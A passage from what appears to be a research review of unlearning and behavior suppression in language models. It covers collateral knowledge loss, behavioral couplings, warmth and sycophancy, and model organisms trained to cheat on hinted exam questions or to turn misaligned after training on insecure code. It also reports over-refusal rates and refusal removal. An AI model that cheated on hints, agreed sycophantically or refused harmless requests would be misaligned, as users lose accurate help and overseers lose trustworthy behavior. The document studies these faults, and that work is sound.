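They also solved the formula for *L* using STEREO's measured damage and got nearly the same value, between 0.0032 and 0.0035, for all five concepts. But they took *κ* from one layer of the model and the damage from another. At the layer where they measured the damage, *κ* was 0.39 for "castle" and 0.36 for "cat". With those values, *L* is about 0.0050 for "castle" and 0.0015 for "cat", so the values no longer agree.

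The evidence supports only the weaker claim that concepts with heavily overlapping activations are harder to erase cleanly with existing methods. This is still useful because a developer can estimate *κ* before changing the model.

### Overlap is not dependence

A surgeon removing a spleen may accidentally cut the pancreas next to it. More careful surgery would spare the pancreas, but the patient would still lose the spleen's protection against later infections.

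*κ* measures the risk that erasing one concept will damage others that produce similar activations. Erasing "horse", for example, risks damaging a model's ability to draw donkeys because the two concepts' activations are similar, but nobody has shown that drawing a donkey requires the ability to draw a horse. A high *κ* therefore doesn't mean that the target has a hidden function.

A low *κ* doesn't rule out collateral damage either. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines questions about unfamiliar people by default, and without that default it would invent facts about them, even if the two behaviors had no activations in common. A developer who relied on *κ* alone could wrongly conclude that the default was safe to remove.

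Comparing models with different degrees of separation can help distinguish shared structure from dependence. When biology is unlearned, the damage to medicine should shrink as the subjects separate if it comes only from shared structure, but persist if understanding medicine requires biology. In the Wikipedia experiment, separation removed about three quarters of the damage to medicine and the other nearby subjects under weighted gradient ascent, which suggests that most of it came from shared structure. The rest could come from dependence, leftover entanglement or the crudeness of the unlearning method. Some of the damage that disappeared could also have come from dependence. Medical articles contain some biology, so the separated models may have learned what they needed from those articles and stored it outside the part reserved for biology, where unlearning did less harm.

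## Knowledge lost without showing on standard tests

Developers usually check an unlearned model for damage by giving it a standard test such as MMLU. The score often falls by only a point or two, even when the model can no longer answer harmless questions about topics close to what it unlearned.

### Why the exam score barely moves

In their 2024 work on the WMDP benchmark, Li and colleagues also used RMU on two larger open models. Like Zephyr-7B, both got worse at virology, and all three models got worse at computer security. The table gives MMLU scores before and after unlearning.

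| Model | Virology | Computer security | College biology | Whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65 → 45 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84 → 46 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80 → 58 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Random guessing scores 25%, so two of the three models had no measurable knowledge of virology left. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the method "unlearns too much".

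A large loss in virology barely changes the overall MMLU score because only 166 of the 14,042 questions are about virology. Zephyr-7B's loss of 26.5 points there lowers its overall score by 26.5 × 166/14,042, or about 0.3 points. Yi-34B's larger losses in virology and computer security together lower its score by only about 0.7 points. MMLU doesn't test most narrow topics at all, so losing knowledge of them may not affect the score.

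Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to a model's ability to write. Li and colleagues scored each question by checking which of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability, so a model could pass without being able to write a sentence.

Researchers still rely on MMLU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which proposes a new unlearning method, uses MMLU accuracy to judge what the model has kept, mainly in subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity.

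### Looking for knowledge holes

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, went looking for the damage that such exams miss. They define a knowledge hole as a question that meets four conditions:

- It is a valid, well-formed question.
- The original model answers it well.
- The unlearned model answers it badly.
- The information in the forget set doesn't answer it.

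The last condition excludes anything the developers meant to remove.

They tested four methods, using three of them to unlearn 50 harmful answers, on subjects such as drugs and weapons, from a version of Mistral-7B. GAKL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model's output on the retain set. LLMU combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, and also trains the model to give irrelevant replies to harmful prompts. NPOGD combines negative preference optimization with ordinary training on the retain set. For the fourth method, RMU, they used the unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released.

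For "adjacent" questions, one of two types of test question, a language model took keywords from the forget set and wrote harmless questions about them. If a harmful text described mixing bomb ingredients, for example, a question might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking. Filtering left 161 questions for the first three unlearning methods and 105 for RMU.

For the wider set, the researchers trained another language model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. This question writer received the top reward of 10 if a question was valid and the unlearned model answered with gibberish, and no reward if the question was invalid. It also received a bonus for variety. They kept only the questions that scored 10, then removed near-duplicates and any that overlapped with the forget set. This left 75 to 350 questions for each method.

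A separate language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete or unintelligible reply. Before unlearning, none of the answers to adjacent questions scored 1, and at most 1% of the answers to the wider questions did.

| Method | Adjacent questions scoring 1 | Wider questions scoring 1 | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.2 |
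| GAKL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.6 |
| NPOGD | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5 → 53.6 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5 → 57.4 |

The 98.7% is 74 of the 75 questions in the wider set. All of them had already drawn gibberish during the search, so the figure would be close to 100% however common such failures are on ordinary questions. Estimating that rate would require a random sample of users' questions. The adjacent figures are more informative because the question writer didn't know how the unlearned model would respond, but they apply only to questions built from words in harmful texts.

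The search found holes where few developers would look. The GAKL model repeated the word "here" when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, and the LLMU model responded with a remark about raw fish when asked how to keep teeth healthy. RMU's holes were less scattered, since nearly all the questions the search found for it were about viruses, vaccines and related research.

The researchers' stopping rule also made the damage worse. They trained with each of the first three methods until the model gave no harmful answers to the forget-set prompts. At step 600, the LLMU model still gave harmful answers to two of the 50 prompts (4%), and only 0.6% of adjacent questions scored 1. By step 740 it gave none, but 38.5% of adjacent questions scored 1. Almost all of the measured damage to adjacent knowledge therefore came from removing the last two harmful answers. A developer willing to tolerate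 those two could have avoided most of the damage, although the search still found holes in the step-600 model.

Most of this loss looks like general degradation. The grader's average fluency rating on adjacent questions fell from 4.8 to 2.9 out of 5 with RMU, but a model that had only lost some facts would still write fluently when it got them wrong. The gaps in knowledge are therefore weak evidence that harmless knowledge depended on the harmful material.

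Fluency also helps explain why MMLU missed so much of the damage. MT-Bench, another fixed benchmark, requires written answers, and the LLMU model's score fell from 6.70 to 5.08 out of 10. A fixed test can therefore detect some of this damage if it requires the model to write.

### Repairs that opened new holes

Ko and colleagues tried to repair the LLMU model by training it on the questions it failed. Ordinary training restored the adjacent answers to roughly their original quality, but harmful answers returned for 10% of the forget-set prompts, and a repeat of the search found new questions, 65.5% of which scored 1. They also tried training the model to match the original model's output on the failed questions. The new failures were then less severe, with 15% scoring 1, but harmful answers returned for 90% of the prompts, as might be expected, since the original model gave harmful answers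 too.

They then tried to prevent the holes by adding 600 of the discovered questions and 100 adjacent ones to the retain set, unlearning again, and searching for new holes, for three rounds. This time the harmful answers did not return. The share of adjacent questions scoring 1 went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%. In every round, at least 87% of the newly found questions scored 1.

That last figure has the same limitation as the 98.7%. There were always more holes to find, but the total damage may still have shrunk. The swings in the adjacent results may partly be chance, because results varied widely when the researchers repeated a version of LLMU with different random seeds. Still, a developer can't assume a model is sound because it now correctly answers the questions it used to fail.

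### How far the damage reaches

A later paper, *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025), measures damage at increasing distances from the unlearned topic. It starts from 584 topics in WMDP's biology questions and ranks the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each. For influenza B virus, the ten closest include other kinds of influenza, the articles ranked 50 to 100 include rhinovirus, and those ranked 250 to 500 include herd immunity. Articles ranked beyond about 500 are mostly unrelated. A language model wrote five questions per article, for a total of 352,961.

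All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama-3-8B reduced accuracy most on questions close to the unlearned topic. With nearly all of them, accuracy recovered on questions further from that topic, though at different rates. It recovered smoothly with ELM, while TAR and GradDiff did lasting damage at all distances. Earlier tests of the same methods on MMLU had reported only minimal losses.

The profile seemed to depend more on the method than on the model, since ELM produced almost the same curve on four model families. Rinberg and colleagues say the same of RMU, but they ran it on only two families.

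The researchers also found that the unlearned models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on questions about the closest articles. They conclude that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying concepts. But part of the gap may come from how the articles were ranked. The article ranked closest to the herbicide Agent Orange is about an album of the same name, and the gap shrinks when the researchers use a direct measure of similarity instead of rank. All the questions are multiple choice, so damage to the models' long answers would probably not show up in the results either.

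Other studies also find that damage concentrates near the target. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) compared models' written answers before and after unlearning and found the largest changes on retained examples whose activations were close to those of the forget set. *PreUnlearn* (2026) builds on the knowledge-hole work and tries to identify which knowledge is vulnerable before unlearning starts.

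Some loss on examples near the forget set may be unavoidable, because a model that never saw that set might also do worse on them. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) separates this loss from avoidable damage by comparing unlearned image classifiers with ones retrained without the forget set. Several unlearning methods damaged performance on nearby examples that the retrained classifiers still classified correctly.

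### Spread that developers want

Unlearning that spreads beyond its targets can also be useful. Nobody can list every harmful answer a model might give, so a developer may hope that unlearning some will remove others.

In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B and a version of Mistral-7B to unlearn harmful answers to 100 requests, then tested them on 100 different harmful requests. They disguised the test requests with ten hand-written jailbreak prompts, meant to get around a model's refusals. Without any defense, Llama gave harmful answers 67.8% of the time and Mistral 74.2%. A form of negative preference optimization that also trained the models to refuse cut these rates to 0.8% and 1.7%. Refusal training alone cut them only to 54.3% and 27.3%.

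Besides refusing, the models became less likely to produce the words of a harmful answer. In an answer about hiring a killer, which was not in the training data, Llama's probability for the word "criminal" fell from 51% to 0.004%. Zhang and colleagues note that harmful answers form a distinct cluster in the model's activations and often share steps, such as using a fake ID. But harmful answers also share phrases such as "Here's a plan", which became much less likely at the start of a harmful answer. The unlearning that spread to other harmful answers therefore partly suppressed a way of answering, and the knowledge behind those answers may have survived.

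This spread did surprisingly little harm to related knowledge. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 harmless questions close to the unlearned material, such as how cash machines prevent fraud, and Llama still gave useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%. These results are much better than those of Ko and colleagues, possibly because the retain set had 1,000 varied conversations. But Zhang and colleagues didn't search for failures, and by the rule of three, even a perfect score on 100 questions would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

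The damage appeared more clearly as over-refusal. After unlearning, Llama refused 29.6% of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 4.0%. Circuit Breaker, another unlearning method, raised the rate only to 5.2% and blocked the jailbreak prompts nearly as well, so a large increase isn't inevitable.

The useful spread also has limits. For example, it worked less well on requests to write persuasive propaganda, probably because propaganda can be written in countless ways and has no fixed set of steps to unlearn.

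### Uneven forgetting across languages

A fact unlearned in one language may survive in another. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU's questions about invented authors into nine other languages and trained Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model, on all the versions. They then made the model unlearn two of the authors in one language at a time. After unlearning in English, the model made up a different prize when asked in English what one author had won, but it still correctly named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French.

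They measured the probability of the correct answers after unlearning as a share of their probability before it. Unlearning in English with a version of gradient ascent that penalizes departures from the original model left the following shares.

| Language of the question | Share of the original probability remaining |
|---|---|
| English | 0% |
| French | 14% |
| Russian | 38% |
| Hindi | 81% |

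Unlearning in Russian left 20% in English, a larger effect than unlearning in English had on Russian. Forgetting spread much less with negative preference optimization, which left 71% in French and 98% in Hindi after unlearning in English. Farashah and colleagues conclude that forgetting mostly stays in the language where it was done, which fits negative preference optimization better than the method in the table.

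Forgetting spread somewhat more between languages with similar grammar, but the correlation was only 0.35 to 0.40, so grammatical similarity accounts for about 12–16% of the variation. The side effects were also hard to predict. After unlearning in English, the model's predictions of ordinary text worsened most in Indonesian, which a developer testing only in English would have missed.

By contrast, training the model in English to answer "Unknown" instead of endorsing a national stereotype made it choose stereotyped answers less often in all ten languages. But the test was multiple choice and always offered "Unknown", so the model may partly have learned to prefer that option. The researchers had to add a constraint to stop the model from giving neutral replies to unrelated questions.

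### Can dangerous knowledge be separated at all?

Some critics argue that unlearning dangerous capabilities also removes useful ones, because they are the same capabilities. To write secure code, for example, a programmer has to understand how attackers exploit insecure code. Li and colleagues accept part of this. They warn that unlearning cybersecurity may harm defenders as much as attackers, and they didn't unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure it would be worth the loss. They suggest giving the original model to approved researchers and the unlearned one to everyone else.

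Suppose facts A and B together imply C, and a developer wants to remove only C. A model that retains A and B and can reason may infer C again. To prevent this, the developer has to remove A or B, weaken the model's reasoning in general, or stop it from combining these two facts while it combines others normally. The last option would do the least harm, but training tends to produce general solutions more easily than narrow exceptions, as Soligo and colleagues found with harmful behavior.

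The results suggest that dangerous and benign knowledge can be at least partly separated. RMU cut Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while the model's college biology score fell by only five points. The damage also varies in ways that the subject matter can't explain. Wybitul and colleagues used the same articles but reduced the damage by training models to store biology separately. In the image classifiers, retraining preserved examples that unlearning damaged. If the subjects were inseparable, neither change should have helped so much.

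Unlearning looks less promising for skills that harmful and legitimate work share than for isolated facts. Virology knowledge fell along with bioweapons knowledge in all three of Li and colleagues' models, and nobody has shown that a model can lose the ability to attack software while keeping the full ability to defend it.

The argument about A, B and C remains largely untested. Li and colleagues used WMDP and MMLU to score the model's immediate choice of a letter, without letting it reason first. RippleBench suggests that much of the knowledge around a target survives unlearning, so a model that reasons well might be able to work out an answer it can no longer recall.

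## Unwanted behaviors that are tied to wanted ones

Developers also try to remove unwanted behaviors, such as cheating or agreeing with whatever the user says. Sometimes training a model on one behavior also changes another. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) call this link a behavioral coupling. Some couplings seem easy to break. Others may exist because both behaviors use the same process inside the model, in which case removing the unwanted behavior could damage the wanted one.

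### How documents can link two behaviors

Hahm and colleagues deliberately coupled traits by inventing three characters with two traits each. Ducky explains science like a playful rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. Quanquer is fascinated by quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. For each character, a language model wrote 1,000 documents, including encyclopedia entries, news stories and excerpts from novels. The researchers mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary web text and trained two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, on the mixture to predict the next word, as in pretraining.

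This had almost no visible effect. When the researchers described a problem with a friend, for example, the models never discouraged the friendship. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the character's traits, such as Ducky's way of explaining science. The other trait then appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, depending on the character and the model. Models given the same fine-tuning without the documents never showed the other trait.

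Across the three characters, fine-tuning on a trait that only resembled the character's brought out the character's other trait at most 10% of the time, compared with 49% to 93% when the trait matched. For example, when the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to explain science like Mickey Mouse instead of a rubber duck, it discouraged friendships in only 4% of responses. The documents may have taught some of this selectivity for Acaciawl, because the instructions for writing them included a rule that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree. The instructions for Ducky and Quanquer had no such rule.

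Couplings can also form chains. The researchers added 1,000 documents about a character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky as a birthday present for classmates. No document mentioned both whisky and talking like a duck, so a developer searching the training data for a document connecting the two would not find one. After the model was trained on all the documents and then on duck-style science, it recommended whisky in 64% of responses. Similar chains worked in 71% of responses for Quanquer and 100% for Acaciawl.

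A coupling can also appear without fine-tuning. Instructing the model to talk like a rubber duck, with no mention of friends, made it discourage friendships in 45% of responses. Steering the model toward one trait could also bring out the other, even after the researchers removed the part of the steering direction that pointed toward the other. Overlap between the two directions therefore doesn't fully explain the link, and a developer who checked only for overlap might miss it.

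### Cutting a link

Hahm and colleagues also tried to remove the unwanted trait before it appeared. They used negative preference optimization to make the models that had learned from the documents unlearn 1,000 answers showing that trait, such as advice to drop a friend. Then they fine-tuned the models on the wanted trait as before. The wanted trait appeared in 98% to 100% of responses, and the unwanted trait in none.

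This is good evidence that some linked traits can be separated without damage, but a developer whose faulty model already has both traits faces a harder task. The researchers unlearned the unwanted trait before the model showed either one. They showed that a model can learn to talk like a duck without turning against friendship, which doesn't guarantee that an existing duck style would survive the unlearning. The link often worked in reverse, and if strengthening one trait strengthens the other, weakening it may damage the other too. Training on the desire to conquer humanity brought out the interest in quantum mechanics in 97% of responses, and training on acacia trees brought out owls in 100%, though the reverse effect for Ducky was zero.

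The researchers also knew exactly which trait to unlearn, and they didn't report general ability scores afterwards. They found zero cases in 100 responses to only ten questions, so the true rate could still be a few percent.

These couplings were also fairly arbitrary. Explaining gravity like a rubber duck doesn't require an opinion about friendship, and the two traits went together only because the documents linked them. A link between behaviors that serve some of the same functions would probably be harder to break.

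### Warmth and sycophancy

Models may learn unplanned links between behaviors from human writing. People who want to seem kind often avoid contradicting each other, so a model trained on their writing may associate warmth with agreement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training a model to be warmer also makes it more sycophantic, meaning more willing to endorse a user's mistaken beliefs.

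Researchers fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on replies from real chatbot conversations that had been rewritten in a warmer style intended to keep the content the same. On questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

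Comparing 7.4 with 11 suggests that about two thirds of the extra errors in the false-belief test would have occurred even if the user had stated no false belief. Warmth training therefore seems to have made the models less accurate in general as well as more sycophantic.

General damage from fine-tuning is unlikely to explain the warm models' errors. Four of the five models kept their scores on MMLU, and the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the difference from 7.4 points to 7.0. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, neutral style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

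The models may have copied some false agreement introduced by the warm rewrites, but this can't be the whole explanation, because instructing models to be warm, without any fine-tuning, had a similar effect. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this on two models in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, an earlier version of the paper. The loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning, but it reached 12 to 14 points in some tests where users stated false beliefs.

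Training on human ratings can strengthen sycophancy too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this happens when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the model's highest-rated answers.

### What a model loses when it becomes less sycophantic

Ibrahim and colleagues' follow-up experiments did not test whether reducing a model's sycophancy makes it colder. Two other studies found that a model made less sycophantic may also stop accepting good corrections.

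Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested separately how a model responds to pressure and to evidence. In one test, the model had answered correctly and the user pushed back without evidence, so the model should keep its answer. In the other, the model had answered wrongly and received a note containing evidence for the right answer, so it should change its answer.

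One study trained four open models on pairs of better and worse replies to make them keep correct answers under pressure. On fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also used the evidence to correct itself 53.7 points less often. Three of the models gave in less often on all four sets of questions. In nine of those 12 cases, the model also became worse at using evidence by at least one of two measures, though sometimes only slightly. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, rarely gave in before training, and the training made it give in more often.

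The two behaviors also looked similar inside the models. On one set of questions, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to giving in to pressure were also among the 50 that contributed most to accepting evidence. Pressure and evidence changed the models' activations in similar directions. But the baseline for both changes was a conversation with no follow-up message, so some of the similarity may come from the mere presence of a second message.

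Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that agreeing with a user's false claim is mostly a bad case of a useful behavior, revising an answer in light of new information. They gave Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models questions along with a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the claim more often when it came from an expert or a reference work than from the user. Telling a model that the user would never see its answer made little difference, which is hard to explain if the model is mainly seeking approval.

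Opus 5 was less sycophantic than Sonnet 5 but also more stubborn. It adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. When the same suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%, although half of these suggestions were correct. Opus 5 may have differed because it was more confident in its first answers. But instructions that warned a model only about deferring to the user also made it less willing to follow reliable sources.

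Shapira and colleagues then looked for the weights responsible for sycophancy in two smaller open models. They scored each weight by its estimated contribution to 512 sycophantic answers, excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, about one in ten million of the model's weights. Sycophancy fell, even on new questions and new kinds of pressure, and performance on general tests barely changed. The models also became less likely to accept correct information from reliable sources, although the researchers had not used any examples of this behavior to choose the weights.

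The researchers checked whether pruning had caused broader damage. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size in the same parts of the network left general performance largely unchanged. The pruned models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from a few examples, so they hadn't lost their general ability to learn from a prompt. The researchers also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, and about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with different sycophancy examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the two behaviors share some of their most important weights but probably not all.

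The pruning had no consistent effect on excessive praise for a user's work or approval of a user's moral views. These may be separate habits, perhaps closer to warmth.

### Suppressing a model that cheats

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, compared ways to remove a behavior that they had deliberately trained into models. Models given a known fault so that researchers can test remedies are called model organisms. One kind in this study cheated on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. When the prompt contained a hint, such as a claim that a senior MIT researcher had answered E, the model chose the hinted answer even though it was wrong.

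Most of the methods for suppressing the cheating used 1,000 other questions with misleading hints, in some cases paired with honest reasoning and the right answer.

- **Supervised training** has the model imitate the honest answers.
- **Gradient ascent** pushes the model away from its cheating answers, with ordinary training on questions that have no hint.
- **GRPO**, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model attempt each question four times. It rewards the right answer and penalizes the one in the hint.
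- **PEARL**, the researchers' own method, adds attempts that start partway through a cheating answer, so that the model practices recovering after it has begun to cheat.

The models answered 200 new questions with and without a misleading hint. The exploit rate is the share of questions on which a model answers correctly without the hint but gives the hinted wrong answer with it. These are the results for the smaller model, Qwen3-4B.

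| | Correct without a hint | Correct with a misleading hint | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.8% | 42.9% | 19.8% |
| After training to cheat | 46.8% | 9.7% | 71.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 39.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Supervised training | 47.4% | 45.6% | 3.9% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 1.3% | 74.8% |
| GRPO after brief supervised training | 40.8% | 41.6% | 1.3% |
| PEARL | 49.7% | 48.1% | 1.6% |

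Gradient ascent has the best exploit rate of any method, but after it the model rarely answers correctly when it sees a hint. The exploit rate counts only switches to the hinted answer, so a model that replies with nonsense whenever it sees a hint gets a perfect score. After gradient ascent, the model answered about 79 of the 200 questions correctly without a hint. With a hint, it got only one or two of those 79 right and switched to the hinted answer on fewer than one, on average. On the other 77 or so, it gave a different wrong answer or no usable answer. Even guessing would have scored about 10%, because questions in this exam have up to ten options.

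The same method failed in the opposite way on a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B. The model kept 56.8% accuracy without hints, but its exploit rate was still 44.7%.

Supervised training and PEARL did much better on both models. After training with either method, Qwen3-4B was more accurate than the original model when given a misleading hint, and less likely to follow the hint.

This study used four kinds of hint, one of which was a claim from an authority, and every hint in the suppression data and the test pointed to a wrong answer. A model could do well by ignoring experts altogether. In their work on sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues found that weakening one kind of deference also weakened useful corrections. A test with some accurate hints would show whether that happened here.

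### Whether the suppression lasts

Developers often keep training a model after fixing a fault, and the fault may come back. He and colleagues trained the repaired models further on either 2,000 examples of cheating or 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. The table shows the exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B.

| Method | Just after suppression | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
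|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

The unrelated examples matter more to most developers, because they wouldn't deliberately train a model to cheat again. These examples roughly doubled the exploit rate with every method, but PEARL started from a lower rate.

PEARL's effects didn't always last longest. On Qwen3-4B, supervised training withstood 2,000 cheating examples better than PEARL did, perhaps because the fault had a recognizable trigger that supervised training could target directly. The unrelated examples were a weak test for this model because they reduced cheating themselves, cutting the exploit rate of the failed GRPO version from 74.8% to 5.2%.

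He and colleagues also studied a behavioral coupling without a clear trigger. Fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. After this training, 29.5% of GPT-OSS-20B's answers to eight open-ended prompts were harmful or otherwise misaligned. Because there was no hint to target, the researchers used 500 general examples of safe behavior. The GRPO and PEARL figures below are for versions that began with brief supervised training.

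| Method | Misaligned answers after suppression | After 18,000 more examples of insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | Under 2% |

The same language model scored PEARL's answers during training and graded the final results, so PEARL might have learned to produce answers that this particular grader scores well. But three other graders also gave PEARL the lowest rates after the extra training. On the unrelated MMLU-Pro questions, PEARL's accuracy was 53.3%, compared with 55.2% for the original model. Practice in recovering from bad starts seems especially useful when a fault can take many forms, though He and colleagues tested only one such fault in detail.

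### Side effects that depend on the replacement

Unlearning can also change behavior because of what a method puts in place of the removed knowledge. Representation misdirection normally pushes the model's activations for hazardous text toward a random direction. *Beyond Forgetting* replaced the random direction with one that represents a concept, such as truthfulness. If **v** is that direction, the forget term becomes

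average of ‖**h** − (**h**₀ + *c***v**)‖²,

so training shifts the activations for hazardous text by a distance *c* toward the concept.

The models still lost much of their hazardous knowledge, but their behavior on unrelated tasks also moved in the chosen direction.

| Test | Before unlearning | Random direction | Concept direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B: score on a test of truthfulness | 55.0% | 55.9% | 62.3% |
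| Zephyr-7B: negative sentences it labels as negative | 82.5% | 77.1% | 43.9% (direction for positive sentiment) |
| Llama-3-8B: harmless requests it refuses | 3.8% | 4.8% | 100% (direction for refusal) |
| Zephyr-7B: capitals it names when given only a country | 24.6% | 11.2% | 69.0% (direction for that task) |

Removing a concept's direction from the activations had the opposite effect. Zephyr-7B's truthfulness score fell to 40.0%, for example.

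A random direction usually changes little because it is unlikely to resemble any particular concept. In a space with *d* dimensions, the probability that the cosine of the angle between the two directions exceeds *ε* in size is at most

2e^(−(*d* − 1)*ε*²/2).

Zephyr-7B has 4,096 dimensions at each layer, so the chance that a random direction has a cosine above 0.1 with a given concept's direction is less than three in a billion. Even among a million concepts, it would probably not come that close to any of them. But random directions can still do harm. After unlearning with one, Mistral-7B answered neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93% of the positive sentences in one test, though it had always given a valid answer to them before.

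The improvements in skill seem to come from abilities the model already had. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B could name 91.5% of the capitals if the prompt asked for the capital. The altered model was mostly better at guessing what to answer when the prompt was only a country name. The same method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on school math problems from 10.1% to 47.2%, but the original model scored 81.8% when the prompt included five worked examples. Qwen2.5-7B also lost much of its general knowledge, as its MMLU score fell from 71.8% to 58.7%.

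Removing the same knowledge of weapons from Zephyr-7B with a random direction hardly changed its truthfulness, so the truthfulness result doesn't show that this knowledge had been making the model less truthful. Anyone who finds a surprising side effect of unlearning can run a similar check by keeping the forget set the same and changing what the method substitutes for it.

### Telling dependence from damage

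If a good behavior depends on a bad one, every method that removes the bad one should harm the good one. A single method that removes the bad one without harming the good one therefore rules out dependence, at least for that model and that test. Supervised training and PEARL both nearly eliminated cheating while the model continued to answer questions correctly, so the collapse after gradient ascent was caused by that method rather than by the loss of cheating.

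Ma and colleagues found a similar case when they trained Llama-3.1-8B only to resist pressure, which severely reduced its use of evidence on the fact-checking questions. When they trained it both to resist pressure and to accept evidence, it gave in 26.4 points less often on those questions and used the evidence slightly more often than before, so most of the original loss was avoidable. The examples of resisting pressure always rewarded keeping the first answer, and the model may have learned to do that whatever the user said.

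The combined training failed to improve both behaviors together in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. The behaviors may be harder to separate in those cases, or the training may just not have been good enough. Steering did no better at separating them. Even after the researchers removed the overlap between the two steering directions, only 10 of 36 settings improved the use of evidence without making the model give in more.

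Shapira and colleagues come closest to showing a real dependence, because their checks make general damage unlikely. But when they chose which weights to remove, they protected only ordinary question answering and instruction following, so they could have removed weights that help a model accept corrections. Repeating the experiment with examples of good corrections in the protected set would be a stronger test. If sycophancy still fell and the model still accepted good corrections, the two behaviors would rely on nearby weights that a careful method can separate.

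A sycophantic model changes its answers because it gives too much weight to a user's unsupported claims. A model that never changed its answers would avoid this problem, but users couldn't correct its mistakes. Developers therefore need to reduce the weight a model gives to unsupported claims without reducing the weight it gives to evidence.

Ibrahim and colleagues showed that making a model warmer also makes it more sycophantic. We can't infer from this whether removing sycophancy would make a model less warm, because traits can be coupled in only one direction, as Ducky's were. The decisive experiment would be to train a warm model against sycophancy and then ask people whether it still seems warm.

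## Safety behavior that relied on the suppressed trait

Suppressing a trait has more serious consequences when the trait was helping to keep the model safe. A model that has become colder or more stubborn is less useful, but it may be no more dangerous. Developers have reasons to suppress refusals, which get in users' way, and a model's suspicion that someone is testing it, which makes the test less reliable. They also filter toxic text out of training data so that models won't repeat it. Each of these steps can make a model less safe or harder to control, but showing that safety depended on the suppressed trait or filtered text is more difficult.

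### Refusals in areas nobody targeted

A chatbot for doctors has to give medical advice that a general assistant might decline to give, and retraining a model for every such use is expensive. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers could instead remove refusals in one area and keep the rest. They used negative preference optimization to unlearn refusals in one area at a time in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and scored refusals in seven areas. After unlearning refusals about safety, Mistral-7B also lost refusals about cybersecurity and religious bias.

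When the target was cybersecurity, the damage was mostly confined to that area. Mistral's refusal score there fell from 67 to 6 out of 100 and its safety score from 94 to 64, but no other area lost more than 7 points. Qwen's cybersecurity score fell from 93 to 10, and no other area lost more than 11 points.

The damage spread much further when the unlearning targeted safety. In the table, "repaired" means the researchers repeated the unlearning and included refusals from the other areas in the retain set.

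| Area | Mistral before | Mistral after | Mistral repaired | Qwen before | Qwen after | Qwen repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 98.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 |
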